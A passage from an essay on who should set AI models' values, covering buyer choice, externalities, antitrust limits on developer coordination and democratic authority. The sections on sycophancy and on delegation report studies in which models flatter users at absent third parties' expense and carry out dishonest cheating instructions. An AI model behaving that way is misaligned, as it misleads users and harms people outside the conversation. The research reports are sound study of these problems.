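which is everything lawful that at least one developer permits. If nine developers out of ten refuse to make the neighbour's picture, her safety depends on the tenth. The middle tier protects outsiders reliably only in the area where all developers agree.

### What a firm may profit from

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath rejects the view that a company has no duty to set such bounds as long as it obeys the law and gives customers what they want. In what he calls the market failures approach to business ethics, society tolerates firms' pursuit of profit because, under the right conditions, competition uses resources efficiently and gives buyers what they want at low cost. A firm may therefore still undercut its rivals, win their customers and drive them out of business.

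This permission does not cover profits that depend on those conditions failing. A firm should not profit by shifting harm onto outsiders, exploiting customers' ignorance or blocking new competitors, even where the law has not yet stopped it. Heath thinks ethics has to go beyond the law here because regulators cannot foresee or police every such case. A developer that attracts customers with a better or cheaper model has earned them, but one that attracts them with the permissive model has gained them through an externality, because that model is worth 1 more to each user only because it does 3 of harm to strangers.

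Heath's approach gives clear answers about the neighbour's image, which has a victim, and the poem, which at most offends a politician. It treats two effects of campaign material differently. A candidate who loses votes to a persuasive leaflet is like a firm that loses customers to a better advertisement, and that is not a market failure. False claims that leave voters worse informed damage a public good, so a developer should not make money from them. But almost every market fails to some degree, and a firm could hardly operate if it gave up every profit that involved an externality. The approach works best for large, identifiable harms that a firm can avoid at reasonable cost.

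### The developer who restrains itself

The main objection to voluntary limits is that developers who adopt them will lose customers to those who don't. Kazeev and Phan concede that this applies to honesty, since users will discard an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch. They therefore propose holding models to a standard somewhat above that of the surrounding society and tightening it as institutions allow.

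Suppose two companies share a million users equally. Each company earns 2 a month from each user of the restrained model but only 1.9 from each user of the permissive one, because the permissive model brings lawsuits and bad publicity. If only one company sells the permissive model, all the users move to it. The table shows the first company's monthly earnings, in millions.

| | Rival sells restrained | Rival sells permissive |
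|---|---|---|
| First company sells restrained | 1.0 | 0 |
| First company sells permissive | 1.9 | 0.95 |

Whatever the rival does, the first company earns more by selling the permissive model. The rival is in the same position, so both sell it and earn 0.95 each, although each would have earned 1.0 if both had sold the restrained model. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A company selling the restrained model could try to keep its users by charging 1 less, but it would lose half its margin, and its rival could cut its price too.

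The objection is weaker for some limits than others. Few people want fake pictures of their neighbours, so a company that refuses to make them keeps nearly all its revenue. But as long as one developer is willing to make them, people can go there instead, so the limit may do little for the victims beyond deterring those who don't bother to look for another model. Limits on persuasion or risky technical help cost companies more revenue, because many ordinary customers run into them.

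In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

### Common limits and the subscribers' lawsuit

If each developer sells a less restrained model only because its rivals do, they can agree to sell only the restrained one. In the example, this agreement would raise both companies' earnings and save outsiders 3 million a month, but it would also take 1 million a month from users. Competition law exists largely to prevent rivals from agreeing to give customers less.

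An attempt at common restraint ran into this problem in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the leading developers to slow the improvement of their models together, amid growing concern about AI evading human control. The proposal concerned the pace of development, not which requests to refuse, but it had the same structure. Each company would hold back something its customers wanted in order to protect everyone, and none wanted to go first. Amodei saw the legal difficulty and wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI later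 said that the company did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in California. They rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that restrain trade, and seek three times their losses and an order to end the alleged agreement. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) explains their unusual theory of loss. Although no company raised its price, the subscribers say that they pay for continued improvements, so the same monthly fee buys less if rivals agree to slow them. They concede in their complaint that this has not yet affected any product.

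According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the subscribers' complaint relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements and does not allege that their safety concerns are fake. The complaint cites the companies' request for a waiver as evidence that they knew the legal risk. The subscribers object to private agreement between companies, which they call a "shortcut", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. This leaves room for limits set by law and for limits that each developer sets alone, where the prisoner's dilemma is worst.

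The subscribers' suit measures only their own losses, but a slowdown meant to keep AI under human control would also benefit people who don't subscribe. Courts may not count that benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for public safety and said that the argument belonged before Congress. An agreement that restricts what models do for their customers in order to protect other people looks uncomfortably similar to the engineers' ban.

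Agreements may still be possible on a smaller scale. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection and oversight. An agreement not to supply what the law already forbids would probably be the safest legally, since it takes away nothing that customers could lawfully buy, but it would also add the least protection for outsiders. Common limits on lawful but harmful help would add more, but would be easier to attack in court.

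The companies have had little success in seeking an antitrust waiver. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but no exemption was in force when the subscribers sued. President Trump rejected calls for regulation, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant the companies an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and freedom to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360 also reported that by October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep newcomers out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in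 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse and proposed another structure for safety talks. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether safety cooperation among competitors fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from regulators.

When Levine updated his account of the lawsuit on 3 October, the companies had not yet responded and no judge had certified the case as a class action on behalf of other subscribers. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the court set the first case conference for 23 December. Even if the companies won, their agreement would cover only the firms that join it, and customers could turn to any other developer. A statute could bind every developer that sells in the country, without the companies having to agree with each other. It would also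 let a legislature, rather than the developers, set the limits, which matters to anyone who doubts that either companies or their customers are entitled to set them.

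## The case that buyers have no authority over effects on others

People can doubt that customers are entitled to set these limits without thinking that customers choose badly. A man might pick an excellent school for a stranger's daughter, but he would still have no right to make that choice. On this view, a customer might likewise choose good limits for an AI model without having the authority to set them for the other people it affects.

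1. A purchase settles a matter with authority because the buyer agrees to the result and lives with it.
2. When a model's values affect third parties, the buyer cannot agree on their behalf, and most of the result falls on them.
3. So purchases cannot settle what models may do to third parties.
4. Most of a model's values affect third parties.
5. So buyers have little left to settle.

Even if purchases cannot settle effects on third parties, buyers could still have a great deal left to decide. The last two steps of the argument, which turn this claim into an objection to buyer choice as a whole, are the weakest.

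### Consumers and citizens

Legal scholars worked out much of this objection in debates about newspapers and television. Sunstein (2000), in *Television and the Public Interest*, called consumer sovereignty "ill-suited to the communications market". He argued partly on economic grounds that, because information is a public good, viewers choosing for themselves watch too little serious programming. His other arguments would hold even if the market worked perfectly. Sunstein thinks American politics aims at deliberative democracy, in which informed citizens reach decisions by giving each other reasons, and audience figures do not show whether television helps them do so. He also faulted Coase, who had written about broadcasting, for treating consumer sovereignty as an obviously correct ideal that needed no defence.

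In his book *Republic.com* (2001), Sunstein contrasted consumer sovereignty with political sovereignty, under which people govern themselves through public discussion and may change what they want as a result. Powe, in *Disease and Cure?*, a review of the book, writes that citizens have duties while consumers have wants. The same person can be both, as when a café owner pays for a model that writes fake reviews of her café but votes for a law against fake reviews. On the authority objection, only her vote counts towards settling whether fake reviews should be allowed, because the people who read them can vote too. Rosen, in *Democratic Time*, describes the two kinds of sovereignty as rivals in "an ideological contest". He adds that the public sphere, where strangers meet as citizens, can win without leading in the ratings, such as when judges and lawmakers respect it or when people who care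 nothing for it feel pressure to serve it.

In *Two Misplaced Objections*, the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker listed ways in which media affect people outside the audience. A newspaper known for its investigations deters officials and executives from misconduct. This benefits everyone, but the newspaper earns nothing from it because misconduct that never happens leaves no story to sell. People who never read benefit when reading makes others wiser voters. They are harmed when it makes others boring or leads them to vote unwisely, damages the surrounding culture, or contributes to a reader robbing or killing them. Baker concluded that the prices of media products bear little relation to their real costs.

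He also objected that markets weigh people's wishes by the money behind them, while democracies distribute some things, such as votes and basic education, more equally. Better prices would not fix this. In *Media Concentration*, Baker (2002) applied the objection to the rules on who may own newspapers and broadcasters. He argued that American regulators and lower courts were replacing democracy, which has the authority to make such rules, with the market as the measure of value.

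### What gives a purchase its authority

A defender of buyer choice need not rely on consent. Hayek's argument rests on what buyers know, Hutt's on liberty and Heath's on the efficiency of competition. None of these extends easily to strangers. Buyers know little about a pensioner whom someone defrauds with a model's help. Mill's harm principle denies that one person's liberty covers injuring her, and competition uses resources well only if prices include her loss. On every theory, then, the buyer's authority weakens at about the same point, when a purchase affects strangers. The theories differ on what would restore it. A correct price is enough if the authority comes from efficiency, but if it comes from consent, the pensioner or someone entitled to speak for her must agree.

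Many buyers choose a model for other people, who bear the results. An employer chooses for its staff, a school for its pupils and a government department for people who claim benefits. The buyer's authority over these people comes from a contract, from parents or from an election, and it is only as legitimate as that source. If a department's model wrongly rejects claims, the department cannot justify this by saying that it is satisfied with the model.

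A buyer can also be free to do something without having the authority to set the rules for it. Drivers may impose some risk on pedestrians without getting each one's permission, but strong sales of fast cars don't justify a higher speed limit. Similarly, a person may use a model that carries some risk for strangers, but strong sales of a permissive model don't show that its risks to strangers are acceptable.

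A purchase also cannot express every relevant wish. Someone who thinks no model should write fake reviews can decline to buy one that does, but the model stays on sale and she still reads its reviews.

### Being affected and having a say

A principle from democratic theory seems to support the objection directly. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *After the Revolution?* (1970), called it the principle of affected interests. Under this principle, everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to take part in that government. If the same is true of markets, the people a model affects should have a say in its values.

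In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin examined what follows from the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Which people a decision affects depends on what is decided, and that depends on who decides. To avoid this circularity, Goodin included everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. He also considered limiting what a group may decide so that its choices don't affect outsiders. Under such a limit, buyers would decide only matters that affect themselves, as the authority objection recommends.

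Critics reply that being affected by a decision is often not enough to give someone a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but none of them should get a vote on it. Similarly, a restaurant owner has no right to keep a customer who leaves because a model honestly told her that the food is poor.

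The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argued in *Democratic Inclusion, Law, and Causes* (2008) that the people who should have a vote are those whom a decision legally binds. This test separates cases that the objection treats alike. A purchase does not bind the pensioner to anything. Her right not to be defrauded protects her, and it would hold even if a majority voted against it. An election does bind people who never used a chatbot, so they have a democratic claim to a say in the rules on how models may influence it. Damage to public debate usually does not bind anyone or violate a particular person's rights, so the objection has the least support there, even without the further argument that persuasion is not harm.

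The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that purchases cannot settle whether models may violate other people's rights, or what rules should govern decisions that bind everyone. For other effects on third parties, a critic of buyer choice has to explain why the people affected have a claim, and not merely an interest.

### How much would be left for buyers

If buyers had no authority over any choice that affects other people, they would have authority over almost nothing. A user who gets used to a curt model may become curt with his family, but his books and friends can also change how he treats people, so the same reasoning would remove his authority over those. Baker's list of such effects includes harm from other people's boring personalities, and few people would say that neighbours should regulate each other's reading to prevent boredom. Baker warned that these effects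 do not justify "illiberal attempts to control people's media consumption" or bans on content that an official thinks harmful.

If only violated rights and binding decisions count, the word "most" in the fourth step is doubtful. Buyers would still have authority over a model's tone, humour, reading level and religious assumptions, and over how firmly it challenges their own plans. They would have none over whether it is willing to forge documents, break into computers or make sexual images of real people. Their authority over what it says about politics, or how hard it bargains with a landlord, would remain in dispute. There is no natural way to count values that would show which of these groups is the largest.

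Buyers may still have much to decide even if most values affect third parties at times, because the same value affects different people in different conversations. A model's bluntness affects only the user when he asks about his own essay, but it also affects his tenant when he asks for a letter about late rent. A rule can therefore restrict threats in letters to tenants and let the model stay blunt in everything else it does for him. Requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas surely far outnumber requests for forgeries, so rules of this kind would let the buyer choose the model's values in most conversations.

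### One person's data and another person's model

This reply assumes that a private conversation stays private in its effects. It may not, because developers train models on people's ratings, and everyone who uses the model gets the result. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, define an externality of exactly this sort. The externality of person n on person m is

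Γ(n, m) = U_m(trained with n's data) − U_m(trained without n's data).

U_m is m's welfare from the model's choices, compared with a model that chooses at random. A negative result means m would have been better off if n had never contributed data.

Suppose a model makes only one kind of choice, between a cautious answer and a blunt one, and only Vera and Sam rate its answers. Vera values a cautious answer 4 units more than a blunt one, and Sam values a blunt answer 2 units more than a cautious one. Each person's welfare is the strength of their preference multiplied by how far the chance of their preferred answer exceeds one half. A model trained only on Vera's ratings is always cautious, and her welfare is 4 × (1 − ½) = 2. If the developer pools both people's ratings without regard to who gave them, the model is cautious half the time, and her welfare is 4 × (½ − ½) = 0. So Sam's externality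 on Vera is 0 − 2 = −2. Sam would get 2 × (1 − ½) = 1 from a model trained only on his ratings and gets 0 from the shared one, so Vera's externality on him is −1.

The developer could instead choose the answer with the greatest total value. Vera's preference is stronger, so the model would always be cautious. Sam's externality on Vera would then be 0, and Vera's on Sam would be −1 − 1 = −2. Their preferences are the same as before, so who harms whom depends on how the developer combines them.

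Real preferences produce the same kind of conflict. Wojtowicz and colleagues used 2,387 people's choices between pairs of AI answers, from a dataset covering five countries. Some people ended up worse off than with a model that chose at random, whether the researchers pooled the ratings in the usual way, maximised total welfare or used a rule that gives nobody a reason to misreport their preferences. Setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone protected the people who did worst but lowered the average, mostly because it meant accommodating a few people with unusual preferences.

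These results support the fourth step less than they first seem to. They show that even a taste for bluntness affects other people, but the formula counts any loss of satisfaction as harm. Vera's loss is like that of a diner whose restaurant caters to other people's tastes, and she can switch to another model or use one that adapts to her. Most people affected by a model they didn't choose cannot do so. The researchers also analysed a survey in which respondents chose which of two patients, each described by a few characteristics, should receive a kidney. There, the formula measures how well an allocation suits the respondents, not the patients' welfare. A developer could apply the formula to someone who never rated an answer, but would first have to find out what that person wants.

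The effects of one person on another are also hard to measure. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated them twice, from separate halves of each person's answers. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.90 in the kidney survey, 0.39 for the AI answers, and 0.08 in a survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. A charge based on such estimates would often fall on the wrong people. The result is better evidence that training a shared model is a collective choice than that any particular user has wronged anybody.

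### A correct price without a say

Charging users for the harm they cause can produce the highest total value, net of harm, without giving any authority to the people harmed. In the earlier example, the permissive model is worth 10 to an ordinary user and 14 to a security researcher, the restrained model is worth 9 to either kind of user, and each use of the permissive model causes outsiders 3 in harm. Suppose there are 900 ordinary users and 100 researchers. The table compares the results if users choose freely, if outsiders alone make the rule and ban the permissive model, and if a regulator charges 3 for each use of it.

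| Who decides | Worth to users | Loss to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,400 | 3,000 | 7,400 |
| Outsiders | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Regulator, with a charge of 3 | 9,500 | 300 | 9,200 |

The charge gives the highest total because only the researchers keep the permissive model. But outsiders still lose 300 and receive nothing unless the government passes the money on. Even if it does, nobody asked them whether 3 was enough. Giving outsiders sole authority would protect them completely, and each researcher would lose 2. Refusals also affect users, as Coase pointed out, so a principle that gives everyone affected a say would include users too and would not let either group decide alone.

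Much of the economic criticism of media markets concerns only total costs and benefits. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* describes a view on which government acts legitimately only when it repairs a market failure, so its authority comes entirely from people's private preferences. On that view, no objection remains once there is a correct charge for effects on others. In Sunstein's democratic alternative, it also matters whether citizens reached the decision by deliberating together.

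Criticisms of the economic case do not necessarily refute the democratic one. Claassen (2011), in *Communication as Commodity*, argues that proponents of the standard argument for non-market media are wrong to start from welfare, expect too much of the media and assume too quickly that markets cannot deliver what democracy needs. Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, thinks Sunstein's worry about people choosing only the media they like "is exaggerated", because everyday life also gives people shared experiences. If both are right, markets do less damage than Sunstein feared, but that does not settle who is entitled to decide how much damage is acceptable.

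A system of charges can still leave authority with the legislature. Sunstein proposed that broadcasters either air public-interest programmes or pay to avoid the duty, which leaves the programmes to whoever can make them most cheaply. Broadcasters would choose how to comply, but the legislature would impose the duty and could set the price of avoiding it. A charge on permissive models could work the same way. Non-customers who can vote would have a say in it as citizens, but children and people in other countries would not.

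Krier hopes that agents will bargain for the people affected by a side effect. Unlike a charge, a bargain requires those people's agreement, so it would answer the consent version of the objection wherever an agent can find them and they are free to refuse. But a poor person may accept a small payment for a serious risk, and bargaining can begin only after someone has decided who holds the right in question.

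### Who draws the limit

A defender of buyer choice may accept that buyers can choose only within limits, but someone must then decide which effects on others the limits cover. That decision is itself a choice of values, and buyers cannot make it by buying. If buyers decide, they are again settling matters that affect other people. If developers decide, outsiders have no more say than before. If a legislature decides, politics rather than the market settles some of the most important values in the model.

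The argument succeeds against anyone who claims that the market can settle all of a model's values, but it is much weaker against someone who wants the market to settle only some of them, because no market has ever made its own basic rules. Sunstein pointed out that "deregulation" of television means a different system of regulation, based on property, contract and tort (the law of compensation for wrongs). CBS could not broadcast as it does without laws that let it exclude others from its frequencies and enforce its agreements. Baker's older example is the post, which from colonial times carried American newspapers at reduced rates funded by high charges on ordinary letters.

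Democracy faces a similar regress. People cannot vote on who may vote until someone has decided who takes part in that first vote, which is the problem Goodin set out to solve. If markets were disqualified because they need an outside starting point, elections would be too.

Existing law can serve as that starting point. Legislatures and courts answerable to the public had already made fraud, forgery, defamation and breaking into computers unlawful before companies sold chatbots. A defender of buyer choice can adopt these limits without inventing new ones, and the people whom fraud injures had some part, as citizens, in setting them.

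This default is easier to justify when a legislature has considered a restriction and rejected it, as legislatures in free countries have repeatedly done with proposals to ban one-sided political argument. The rejection is a democratic decision, and it supports leaving the matter to buyers. In other cases the law has no rule because no legislature has considered the question, so the lack of a rule is not a democratic decision. For instance, developers who train on pooled ratings decide whose preferences count for more, and few statutes address that. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that such choices "concentrate power in whoever sets them" and leave open who should make them.

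The law can also be late. Fake sexual videos of real women began to spread widely online in 2017, eight years before the Take It Down Act. For most of that time, many victims in the United States had to rely on a patchwork of state laws. The delay may get longer as models improve faster. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI development may outpace regulators.

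They also describe how industries can capture the law by using economic power to influence policy, which then brings them more economic power. They are concerned with a future in which AI replaces most human work, but the mechanism does not depend on that. Buyers' money would help pay for the lobbying that decides how far buyers may go. The leading developers failed to win an antitrust waiver in 2026, so they do not always get what they ask for, but a company that benefits from a gap in the law only needs to prevent legislation. Courts can also keep gaps open. Baker found that lower courts increasingly treated rules about media structure as interference with companies' constitutional rights, although the Supreme Court had generally left governments free to make such rules.

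None of this returns authority to buyers. Where the law is out of date or omits an issue by oversight, the question is still open, and a product's popularity does not settle it. Developers can fill the gap provisionally with their own rules, provided that they publish them and defer to the legislature once it decides. Until then, the effects on outsiders depend partly on how much buyers care about them.

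## Whether buyers take other people into account

Some people would accept a less useful model to avoid harming a stranger. In the earlier example, a user who cared enough about strangers would switch from the permissive model to the restrained one without any charge or rule. Researchers have looked for this concern in surveys, small experimental markets and conversations with AI models. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department also tested it among real customers.

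### Approving of a car and buying one

The best-known result concerns self-driving cars. In a rare accident, such a car might have to either hit pedestrians or swerve in a way that kills its own passenger, so its maker has to decide beforehand what it will do. Pedestrians have no say in which car the buyer chooses. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys that asked Americans about such cases.

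Most participants wanted the car to save as many lives as possible. In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

In the third survey, Bonnefon and colleagues asked 259 people to imagine riding with someone else, such as a family member, and to rate how likely they were to buy two kinds of car on a scale of 1 to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, and 19 for one that minimised casualties. A median rating of 50 does not mean that half the participants would buy the car. The gap is still large, even though the same people rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not.

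In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but 33 as a car to buy. Participants already thought this car was moral and wanted other people to have it, so telling them more about the pedestrians would probably not have eliminated the difference.

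In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice of a car's occupants to save more people was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. Among the 393 people in the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a rule could cause more deaths than it prevented, because it would delay a technology that should prevent most accidents.

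Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers would kill 100 people a year if nobody had a self-driving car. If everybody had one, the cars would kill 10, or 9 if they all minimised casualties. If any kind is allowed, half of drivers buy one, and deaths come to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. If a rule allows only the casualty-minimising kind, 30% buy one, and deaths come to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 9 = 72.7. The rule saves lives only if more than about 49.5% of drivers still buy one.

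A limit on AI models can backfire in the same way, but only if people who reject the limited model switch to something worse for outsiders, such as a permissive model run on their own computers. If someone simply stops using AI to write threatening letters, no one is less safe.

Later work supports part of the result. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected about 40 million decisions about such accidents from people around the world and found a widespread preference for saving more lives, but it did not ask what people would buy. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues, 2020) objected that these scenarios are too contrived to guide engineering or policy. The objection is fair for cars, which will almost never face such a clear-cut choice, but it is weaker against the narrower finding that people can approve of a value in other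 people's machines and not want it in their own. Bonnefon and colleagues also warned that they had measured opinion at the beginning of a new issue, and that it might change.

The surveys probably overstate how selfish buyers of AI models are. Buyers of a casualty-minimising car accept a small chance that it will kill them or their child, while users of a restrained model usually give up only some convenience. However, the survey participants knew exactly how many pedestrians would die, whereas people choosing a chatbot see no figure for the harm its other users cause, or even for the harm their own use might cause.

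### Paying to spare an outsider

Answering a survey costs nothing, so to get closer to real purchases, economists have set up small markets in which participants trade for real money and some trades harm a person who is not trading. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2015) reports on markets of this kind in Switzerland and China. Sellers could offer a product that was cheap to make but took money from a third party, or one that cost more to make and did less harm.

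Many Swiss buyers and sellers kept choosing the product that did less harm to a third party, and buyers paid more for it. This mostly held when more sellers competed and when buyers had less information. Buyers treated the third party's welfare much like any other product feature, and wanted less of it as its price rose. The harmful product was more common in China, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others outside the market. In both countries, people were less considerate as buyers than when they made a comparable choice on their own.

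This is the best evidence for relying on buyers' morals, because the participants gave up real money. But buyers who care protect only the people whom their own purchases would have harmed. If 1% of the permissive model's users, the fraudsters and stalkers, cause all the harm, then the harm does not fall at all when 40% of the honest users pay to switch to the restrained model. The average buyer's concern for others helps more where each user does a little damage, as with one-sided posts or fake reviews.

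An earlier experiment suggested that trading itself weakens moral restraint. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) let participants choose between receiving money and saving a healthy mouse that the experimenters would otherwise kill. About 46% of those who decided alone gave up the mouse for 10 euros or less. In a market where a buyer and a seller bargained over the mouse's life, about 72% of sellers were willing to trade at that price. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, then found that people who repeatedly make such a decision alone also become less reluctant. If the cause is repetition and not trading, the finding is less worrying for markets than for chatbots, whose users may make hundreds of requests a month.

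Buyers seem to be more considerate when people discuss the harm outsiders suffer. Bartling, Valero and colleagues (2024) found in *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior* that participants in experimental markets were more considerate after a public discussion.

### The other person in a quarrel

AI models often fail to bring up the other people their answers affect. Suppose two sisters fall out over the care of their mother, and one asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to stop answering the other's calls. The absent sister, a third party, did not choose the model, cannot correct what her sister tells it, and does not rate its answer, but that answer may determine whether she gets an apology.

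Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. Across the comparisons with human answers, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because the human rate was zero in one comparison, which used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced, so today's rates may differ.

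The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, publishing their analysis plans beforehand. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. Participants rated their views on a scale from 1 to 7, and the table compares those who got sycophantic replies with those who got critical ones.

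| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. Neither the tone nor the supposed author of a reply made a significant difference to how participants judged themselves.

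Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the figures measure the difference between the effects of flattering and critical replies. The effects were smallest in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts discussed in those chats, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The ratings also cover only what participants intended to do that day, not whether they later reconciled with the other person.

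Users nonetheless preferred the replies that were worse for the other person. They rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. A company that trains on ratings or tracks which users come back would therefore make its model more sycophantic, even without intending to harm the people its users ask about. Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to correct this, and suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before releasing them.

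Users sometimes object to flattery. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after people complained that it had become too fawning. But users can object only to flattery they notice, and Cheng's participants often called the sycophantic model "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The experiments also cast doubt on the argument that buyers' morals will protect outsiders, which assumes that a buyer's morals stay the same while he uses the product. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so users were less likely to see information that might have made them care. The replies also made users more willing to choose the same kind of model again. Ordinary law doesn't help the absent sister, since nobody has a legal right to an apology.

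### Letting a machine do the cheating

Users may also behave worse when a model acts for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants earned more when higher die rolls were reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about three quarters were honest when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. When they only had to set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, fewer than one in five were honest.

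The first figure supports the view that most people have morals worth relying on. The drop suggests that people are less likely to act on those morals when they don't have to spell out the wrongdoing. A landlord who would never write a false damage report might still tell an agent to "recover as much of the deposit as possible" and not ask how. The product's design then affects how much harm he is willing to cause, though he may not have thought about the design when he chose the product.

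Köbis and colleagues also gave human helpers and language models the same written instructions, and the models were far more likely to carry out the fully dishonest ones. Adding a prohibition reduced the models' compliance, especially when it named the particular kind of cheating, but usually did not eliminate it. An obedient model therefore removes the protection outsiders get when a human helper refuses, as O'Keefe and colleagues feared, and can also weaken the scruples of the person giving the order. Buyers who want an obedient agent have little reason to pay to restore that protection or those scruples.

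### A customer that wanted fewer limits

Governments also buy AI models, and they might be expected to consider outsiders more than other buyers do, because many of the people their purchases affect are their own voters. The clearest test of this so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the defence department, which the administration calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always prohibited two military uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. Both limits protected people outside the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see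 how the defence department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the US defence department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

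Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and a few days later the department formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The buyer-choice view expects a dissatisfied customer to cancel, as the government did, but the ban on contractors used the government's power to change what other buyers chose. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model.

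The government was divided over the purchase. The day after the formal decision, the official who had written the case for the label emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic* (Novak, 2026) reports that in June the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen of the company's engineers on site. The agency apparently cared more about the model's abilities than about the objection to its maker.

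### Customers who left ChatGPT

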